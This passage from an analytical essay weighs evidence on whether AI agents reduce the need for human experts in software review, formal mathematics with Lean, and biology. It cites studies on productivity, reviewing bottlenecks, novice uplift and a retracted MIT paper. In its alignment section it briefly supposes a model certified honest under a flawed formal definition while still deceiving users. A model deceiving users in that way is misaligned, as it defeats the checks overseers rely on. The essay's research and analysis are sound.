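| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

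Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. From intermediate to expert, verified success varies by at most five percentage points. On this evidence, years of specialisation add little beyond a working knowledge of the subject. A laboratory whose agents behaved the same way would want many competent people to direct them, and could manage with few exceptional ones.

That inference is limited because Anthropic measures whether users achieved their own goals, and an expert's main advantage may be choosing better goals. If a researcher asks for the wrong experiment and gets it with all tests passing, that counts as a success.

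Programming skill mattered little. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though perhaps only because they are more likely to write back when they get what they wanted. On this measure, AI has replaced most of an ability that took years to acquire.

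The study's main weakness is that the same model rates both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. A clear, confident conversation may lead it to rate both highly. The session's outcome could also affect the expertise rating, since a competent user can look like a novice when the session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting them.

The two ratings also overlap, because asking Claude to verify its work counts towards a user's expertise rating and also prompts Claude to run tests, which turn an ordinary success into a verified one if they pass. Suppose novices and experts both actually succeed in 60% of sessions, but half of the experts' successes leave firm evidence and only a quarter of the novices' do. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, which is almost exactly what Anthropic found.

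This can't easily explain the whole gap. A session can count as a partial success without firm evidence, yet 23% of novice sessions don't reach even partial success, compared with 8 or 9% of sessions rated intermediate or above. The abandonment rate also depends partly on whether the session produced any code, which can be checked by counting lines. Novices therefore likely really do worse, but the doubling in verified success probably overstates how much worse.

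In sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic estimates that the experts' work was worth about twice as much as the novices', so experts tend to get stuck on harder problems. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery rates. It seems at least as likely that the harder problems narrowed the gap, since they should make recovery rarer, and experts still recovered more often.

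A better test would measure expertise before the session, using work history or an exam, and measure success weeks later by checking whether the code still worked and whether anyone was using it. Anthropic cannot see what happens to code after a session ends. Its sample also excludes automated use, where no person is present to direct the AI.

### Who does the checking

On a shared software project, someone other than the person who submitted new code usually decides whether to accept it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to these reviewers after GitHub released a preview of its autocomplete tool, Copilot, in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its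 projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after the release.

Projects in the supported languages received more code, and contributors had to revise it 2.4% more often before it met the project's standards. The extra code came from peripheral contributors, the least active of whom made 43.5% more commits. Core contributors, who do most of the reviewing, made 19% fewer commits of their own and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

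Part of the 19% drop may have nothing to do with AI, so it is uncertain evidence that expertise is becoming scarcer. Xu and colleagues counted contributors as core if they ranked in the top quarter for commits before Copilot arrived. People picked for an unusually busy or quiet year tend to return toward their usual level the next year, whatever tools they have. Comparing core contributors across languages could remove this effect, but the paper's equation has no separate term for how core contributors in general changed over time.

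The same objection is weaker against the rise in reviewing, because a return to normal activity would have reduced reviewing. But the estimate of that rise is imprecise, and its standard error implies a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. Xu and colleagues also could not see which individuals used Copilot, and the tool was far weaker than today's agents.

In January 2026, the open-source project cURL, which makes software for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of AI-generated reports that took up reviewers' time and gave them nothing to act on. Writing such a report now takes almost no effort, but a reviewer still needs to understand the code to find out that the report is wrong.

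Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) has much better data on companies. They analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and the tickets that firms use to track work. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But they did not complete significantly more tickets, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

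Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms might have been completing larger tickets instead of more of them, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no change in the predicted times. They also found no significant change in the number of engineers, though their estimate doesn't rule out a decline of up to 13.8%. Firms chose when to adopt AI, so other changes made at the same time could have affected the results. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that checking limits how much agents can add.

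Demirer and colleagues find that the gains shrink in the same way for individual developers. With all three generations of tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for people to use).

To explain this, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of software production as a combination of the code that arrives from the previous stage and the human effort spent on it. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values either will do. They estimate 0.25, which is close to the shoes. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, the formula is

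output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of incoming code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.

| Incoming code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, while ten times the code raises it by only 26%, and adding more would make no noticeable difference. At that point, doubling the human effort doubles the output. Human effort has become the bottleneck, much as in the 100-hour project, where faster execution soon stopped helping.

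Releases may lag behind code for other reasons. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one, which a count of releases would miss. The bottleneck may also be customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps across four marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They can't tell from their data whether the additional apps were poor or buyers hadn't found them.

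A shortage of reviewing time is also different from a shortage of reviewing skill. Chen and Stratton show that review slowed down, but their main results do not show whether it required senior engineers. Xu and colleagues found that experienced people took on more reviewing, but their study is older and less certain. If ordinary developers with good AI help could review as reliably as core contributors, firms could relieve the bottleneck by reassigning staff. Demirer and colleagues raise another possibility, that agents may come to write code that needs less review.

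Evidence from one AI company counts against a serious bottleneck, at least for now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where checking is easiest. Research code may need less review than commercial software, because a team often runs it once and discards it. But less review is risky in alignment research, because an unnoticed bug in an experiment can lead to a false conclusion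 about a model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute. That is a high share for a company with some of the best coding models. But "steer" could mean anything from giving a one-line instruction to an experienced engineer spending an afternoon on corrections, so the figure is stronger evidence that most changes still involve people than that those people must be experts.

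## Mathematics: what experts still do when proofs are checked by computer

Software tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, so they can miss faults. Mathematicians have a stronger check. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can confirm every step, and nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see what experts still do once a machine handles much of the checking.

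AI also produces far more mathematics than experts can read. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes early adopters doing in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months. By autumn 2026, AI models were settling questions that whole fields had worked on for decades.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their mathematical results, is a programming language in which people or AI models can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules, regardless of who found the step or how. An author can leave a gap by typing the placeholder "sorry", but a one-line command lists every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on. A mathematician can therefore rely on a Lean proof without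 trusting the AI that wrote it.

But the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what the theorem was supposed to mean. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. In other words, for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Someone might write this in Lean as

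`theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2))`

The arrow means "if … then", so proving the line requires only a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. Zero works because it is never greater than n, and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its first half is false. Lean accepts this one-line proof, which has nothing to do with twin primes. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the real conjecture.

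A wrong definition does the same damage and is harder to spot, because it may be in a different file. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation behind Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that checking that a formal statement matches the intended one "needs human experts to read the Lean code". He added that some of OpenAI's formalisations seemed to prove less than the accompanying papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, likewise worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or models coding the wrong theorem into it.

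Gasarch also cites a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation does not match the written proof published with it. This is a different problem, because if the formal statement is right, the theorem holds even when the written proof takes another route or contains a mistake. Readers may, however, learn a wrong reason why the theorem is true.

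Checking a statement and its definitions takes far less reading than checking a proof. Producing the formal proof used to take the most work, because Lean requires steps that mathematicians skip. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, works through a short, well-known proof about randomised computation. One step needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, which fails for some small values of n (2, 3 and 4, if k is 2), so those need separate treatment. Another step, that a computer can quickly combine a list of yes-or-no tests with "or", is so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account. Proving it in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is very complicated.

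Fortnow drafted a post to explain why some of OpenAI's new results, including one about computation with very little memory, had no Lean proof. OpenAI then released a Lean proof of that result. The effort needed to formalise proofs is evidently falling fast, so it may not limit anyone for much longer.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 proofs in 722 papers. Three days later, according to Quanta Magazine, 42% of the papers had a formal proof, and the company had withdrawn three because of a misplaced minus sign. The best-known result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002.

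The conjecture is about systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3 and x₂ − x₃ = 1, with arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find by picking any value for x₁ and working out the others one by one. If the best choice satisfies only 99% of the equations, this method can fail badly, because one bad equation passes a wrong value on to the rest. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, gives the precise claim that even when 99% is possible, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, nobody can expect to do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods.

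People did little to guide the system. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that OpenAI ran its latest internal model on about 4,000 open problems, with roughly three hours of heavy computing for each, and the model solved about a tenth. OpenAI's staff chose the problems from questions that mathematicians had already posed and agreed were important, so the release does not test whether AI can find good questions.

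Lean confirmed the proof before any person understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. It named earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it scattered related claims. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for the two main properties of one component, and it gathered them from across the paper. The core of the proof was a new error-correcting code (a way of storing information so that it survives damage), which she called "alien craziness".

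Moshkovitz then spent nearly all her time on the proof for several weeks, working with Khot, two other leading specialists (Johan Håstad and Dor Minzer) and Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks on it. She could now describe the alien code as "Hadamard with a noise test", a variation on a construction that every specialist knows. She had also picked out two ingredients that might be useful elsewhere, one of them a trick for bounding probabilities. The Lean check had confirmed the result but had not provided this description or identified the reusable ingredients.

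Those weeks covered one result out of 377. If each of the others took one expert three weeks, understanding the whole release would take more than 20 years of work. Most are probably easier than this one, but few will attract four of the leading experts in a field.

Some of the difficulty came from bad writing, which AI can fix. Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the proof and got one, according to Gasarch. But clear writing may not be enough for a reader to understand a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985. His adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague found another proof.

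### VP ≠ VNP

Leslie Valiant posed the second problem in 1979. It compares two ways of getting a number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products, and the only difference is that some products in the determinant have minus signs. The minus signs allow products to cancel, so a computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

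More exactly, the question is how many additions and multiplications an algebraic circuit needs, where a circuit is a recipe that may reuse its intermediate results. VP is the class of polynomials (of moderate degree) with short recipes. VNP is a larger class that also includes certain enormous sums of them. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so the classes differ exactly if the permanent has no short recipe. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound: for an n × n grid, the number of operations is at least

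2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0.

Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k × log n), with logarithms to base 2. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k × log n for every k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. If c were 1, the bound would exceed n³ only once n was greater than about 134 million.

Anthropic posted the proof on 23 November. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. The company's researchers helped with the presentation, and no mathematician had checked the proof when it went online. Later that day OpenAI released its own proof, which also had a Lean version but gave a slightly weaker bound.

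A sceptical expert needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 73,000 lines. If the definition of a circuit had accidentally allowed additions but not multiplications, no circuit could have computed even ad + bc, and the theorem would have been trivially true. A second formal proof of the same theorem is useful if the two companies wrote their definitions separately, because the same slip would have to appear in both to undermine the result. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the Lean proofs certify correctness well beyond what journals normally require.

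Experts could outline this proof within a day, though outlining a proof falls far short of understanding it. Aaronson, writing "from what little I understand so far", described a clever compression step followed by diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Fortnow named the main tools and noted that the proof makes almost no use of algebraic geometry, the basis of a long-running research programme on the same problem, but he could not say what this means for that programme. The familiar technique at the end probably made this proof easier to relate to known methods than the Unique Games proof was.

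The two men drew different conclusions about P versus NP, the more famous problem for which Valiant's question was considered a warm-up. Fortnow thinks the new method cannot handle ordinary computation, which leaves P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson thinks an AI could prove P ≠ NP at any time, and he raised his confidence that it is true from 95% to 96%. Both accept the verified theorem. Deciding what a result implies is the last of the five stages of research, and the proof checker did not help with that here.

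Some problems also have answers short enough for people to confirm without Lean. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is an explicit list of formulas that anyone with algebra software can check. Fortune (2026) reports that people had verified it by the next morning in London.

### Amateurs and experts

If AI finds the proof and a computer checks it, an amateur should be able to do as well as a professor. The best place to test this is the list of more than a thousand questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them easy to state. In spring 2026 Liam Price, who had no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro one of these questions, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model produced a proof that specialists had missed for decades.

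Specialists, including Terence Tao and Jared Lichtman, then reworked the argument. In their paper, they credit the initial proof of the first theorem to the model running on its own, but they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves. They also extended the method to related theorems. The model helped with one of these too, but people supplied the central construction and suggested some of the intermediate steps.

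Experts who use AI can contribute just as little at the start. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. In a passage quoted by Aaronson, they write that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Unlike Price, they could then carefully verify, simplify and clarify the proof themselves, and they did.

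Specialists can also take a result further. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about distances between points, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

On this evidence, expertise no longer makes much difference to who can get a proof from a model, but it matters a great deal to what happens to the proof afterwards. These cases are all successes, so they do not show how many wrong proofs amateurs produced. An amateur with a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem can safely submit it unchanged. Without one, the amateur can do little to tell whether a proof is correct, and someone else has to find any mistakes.

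### From proving theorems to understanding them

In January 2025 Fortnow expected that checkers such as Lean would soon let referees spend less time checking proofs and more time judging whether a result deserved publication. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that journals might one day require computer-verified proofs. The tools arrived roughly as he predicted, but far more papers arrived too, many without formal proofs.

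Experts are still a severe bottleneck where there is no formal proof. Mihalis Dafermos, an authority on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several of OpenAI's papers in that area were too vague for him to find a specific flaw. An algebraic topologist complained that mathematicians must either check everything the company produces or concede that the conjectures are proved, and that mathematicians lack the resources to correct the record.

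Journals and conferences face a similar problem. In September 2026 Aaronson described editors and conference committee heads bracing for an onslaught of submissions. He thought AI would have to do part of the reviewing because people could not keep up otherwise.

Most of the new papers that interest Aaronson carry a statement about how the authors used AI. In some, the authors say the main result came entirely from a model, but they understood it and take responsibility for it. Readers have to take the authors' word for this. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word such statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge researchers.

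Live questions are a better test, and a group of theory faculty wants universities to use them when hiring. Under their proposal, which Fortnow quotes, committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and examine how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Counting papers no longer reveals much, since a long list may reflect good prompting or access to expensive models. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could question candidates, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about this.

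Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra go further in a guest post on Aaronson's blog. They want the main theory conferences to open a separate track for short papers that introduce definitions, ask new questions or explain a pattern. Authors would supply a Lean certificate in place of the proofs, and reviewers would ignore how hard the proofs were. To show what would be left for theorists, they imagine a machine in 1965 that could tell whether any problem has a fast algorithm. They argue that people would still have wanted to know why some problems have one and others don't, and that the theory of NP-completeness, which answers part of that question, would have been just as valuable. They admit that the next generation of models may be able to supply definitions and theories too.

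Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the Erdős problems, has reorganised it to emphasise why results are true, because people had begun to treat the list as a scoreboard.

Researchers still need to understand results that have been verified. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment produced by AI. The treatment has a formal certificate and has succeeded in a large trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and critics replied that a dying patient would of course accept. They are right about the patient, who only needs to know whether the treatment works. A researcher needs to know more in order to decide whether it would work for a different cancer, or what to try when it fails.

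Alignment researchers usually need to know why a result holds, because they test today's model to decide what to do about the next one. A result that nobody can explain is a poor guide to a system that differs from the one tested.

### Which alignment questions a checker could settle

People can state some alignment questions as precisely as a theorem, and for those a computer could replace the expert who reads the proof. Nobody has a formal specification for most of the important alignment questions.

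| Question | Does a formal specification exist? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem about a training method follow from its assumptions? | Yes | Whether real models satisfy the assumptions |
| Can an agent's software ever write outside its permitted folder? | Yes, given a formal description of the computer system | Whether the description matches the real system |
| Does a small network's output stay within set limits for every input in a given range? | Yes | Whether inputs in use will stay in that range |
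| Did a new method reduce deception? | No, though a program can compute a benchmark score | Whether the benchmark measures deception |
| Is a model trying to do what people intend? | No | Nearly everything |
| Is a model safe enough to release? | No | Nearly everything, including how much risk is acceptable |

The first three tasks are crisp, and AI that can prove hard theorems should make them take much less effort. Even for these tasks, the work in the third column requires someone who knows how models behave in practice.

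People may be able to move some questions up the table. Cryptographers once had only a rough idea of what it would mean to prove that you know a secret without revealing it, until they found a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. Someone might do the same for honesty. But a wrong definition would be as easy to satisfy as the faulty twin-prime statement, and the consequences would be worse. If the definition covered false statements but not misleading omissions, a model could be certified as honest while still deceiving its users.

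## Laboratory and published science: novices, experts and the load on reviewers

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so biologists usually have to test an idea in a laboratory to find out whether it is right. This takes weeks and practical skill. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps people without laboratory training. AI helped far more in the study that used written questions than in the one that used laboratory work.

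### Novices answering questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one long programming task each, either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

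AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a right answer (right answers for every wrong one).

Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts on four of the eight sets of problems. The experts could search the internet but not use AI, and novices with AI beat them on three of the four sets. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and experts with AI might still have been well ahead of novices with AI.

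The novices would often have done better by submitting the model's answer. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Novices with AI did beat the best model alone, 28% to 21%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but that result is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

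On written tests, users failed to draw out correct answers that the models could give. Knowing more biology would have helped them choose between answers, but so would always submitting the best model's answer. Someone with the answer key first has to check that the model is accurate enough to rely on in this way.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

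The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result cannot show AI was useless. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the chance of finishing without AI to 2.6 times that chance. Experts and forecasters surveyed for the study had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without, so the tasks were evidently much harder for beginners than they had expected.

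AI did help participants get further, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

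If a few steps defeat nearly everyone, one would expect novices with AI to get further without finishing measurably more often. For example, if 60 of every 100 novices with AI reach the hardest step, compared with 40 of every 100 without it, and one in ten of those who reach it get past it in either group, then six finish with AI and four without. A trial of this size would almost always miss that difference.

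### Why the two tests disagree

A novice can complete a written test by copying correct answers, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the instructions and notice when something goes wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The models also gave wrong advice, which added to the problem of manual skill. On one task, they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question, and that this could explain why trained researchers report larger gains from AI. The trial included no trained researchers, so it cannot test this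 explanation. Participants with more biology experience did not gain detectably more from AI, but nearly all participants were near the bottom of the experience scale.

The laboratory study provides less evidence than the written study that users left the models' knowledge unused. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, participants who uploaded more images did no better, and neither did those who used the models more. Participants who were struggling may have used the models more, which could hide a benefit.

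Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models should recommend the wrong materials less often, but they will not by themselves give anyone manual skill. Alignment research rarely requires that skill because an agent can run most experiments on a computer. In that respect it is closer to the written test, although it usually has no known correct answers to check results against.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

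AI agents can also do the computer-based part of biology themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a long run of repeating DNA that resembles part of CRISPR. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, and it later became the basis of modern gene editing.

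The company's preprint (a paper made public before peer review), *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, presents the search as a way round a shortage of experts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that standard software finds only the features it has been programmed to look for. Experts therefore have to look through the results of DNA database surveys for anything strange, and the databases double in size every four years.

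*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, found about 200,000 groups of the enzyme type they wanted, and ended with 19 reports for people to read. One agent, while examining the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". People and agents divided the work roughly as follows.

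| Stage | What people did | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picked the type of enzyme and the database, and wrote the brief | Opened new lines of search as they went |
| Carrying it out | Built the software in which the agents worked | Planned and ran the search |
| Checking | Reviewed the 19 reports and ran the laboratory tests | Reviewed one another's tasks and searched the literature for earlier descriptions |
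| Interpreting | Are still trying to find out what the system does | Suggested why the pattern might matter |

According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such agents are good at grunt work when experts in the field direct them. The search can't show how much the experts' direction mattered, because nobody gave the agents a beginner's instructions for comparison.

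Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was not new. He says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas*, 2026). He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. In comments to CNN quoted by Recul, he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". According to a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

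Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying, which he says he can't demonstrate. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. His work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare it with the company's.

If the findings are the same and nothing leaked, the agents repeated within a day what a specialist had found over years of research. That would be strong evidence that they can do the searching an expert does. It would also show how hard it is to check whether a discovery is new, since an agent that searches the published literature will never find an unpublished dissertation. If Mestre is right about human direction, the case is weaker evidence of what agents can find without experts.

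The larger uncertainty is what the system does. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules, so the virus evidently uses them somehow. But the preprint does not show that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those molecules, and nobody has shown that the system can edit genes. When Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown.

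Some biologists think the company called it a discovery too early. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* quoted a widely shared post arguing that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive, calling the work "genuinely intriguing". Both views can be right, because the agents saved experts a great deal of searching, but 19 reports can easily lead to years of laboratory work, and people have to decide which reports are worth that work.

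Where a laboratory test gives a clear result, agents can get further on their own. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which two of its models designed proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement. More than a fifth of the designs worked, with success rates from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Anthropic expects expert protein designers to get better results by guiding the models and commenting on intermediate results, but the campaign did not test this.

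### A paper that supports nothing

For about six months, the most cited evidence that AI favours expert scientists was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* appeared online in November 2024. According to The Decoder, it described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, where those with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. Toner-Rodgers claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while the weakest third gained little.

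On 16 May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion, and Toner-Rodgers is no longer at the university, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*. MIT has not explained publicly what was wrong with the data. The paper is therefore not evidence for any of its claims, including the one about expert judgement, and it does not corroborate the Kenyan trial, in which stronger business owners seemed to pick better advice.

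People believed the paper partly because it appeared to have a large sample, a random rollout of the tool and a precise account of why some scientists gained more than others. That account also appealed to readers who already thought AI would make human judgement more valuable. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that the paper had "floored" professors and impressed a Nobel laureate in economics, and Futurism lists the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the publications that covered it. But the company was anonymous, so readers could check the paper's reasoning but not its data.

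The Wall Street Journal reported that the first doubts to reach MIT came from a computer scientist with experience in materials science. In January 2025 he asked Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had praised the paper, how the technology worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to the university. Both are leading experts in their field, but answering his questions required knowledge outside economics.

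### More papers, the same reviewers

Checking one suspicious paper took MIT months, and AI has made convincing papers much easier to write. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main website for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for 2027.

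Times Higher Education reported that submissions to arXiv still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. That was 4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% a month that would double submissions in two years. One month is too little to judge the limit by, especially as submissions vary with the academic calendar. But a limit per person only restrains the most prolific submitters. It also treats good and bad papers alike, so it delays a researcher with three sound results but not someone with one worthless result.

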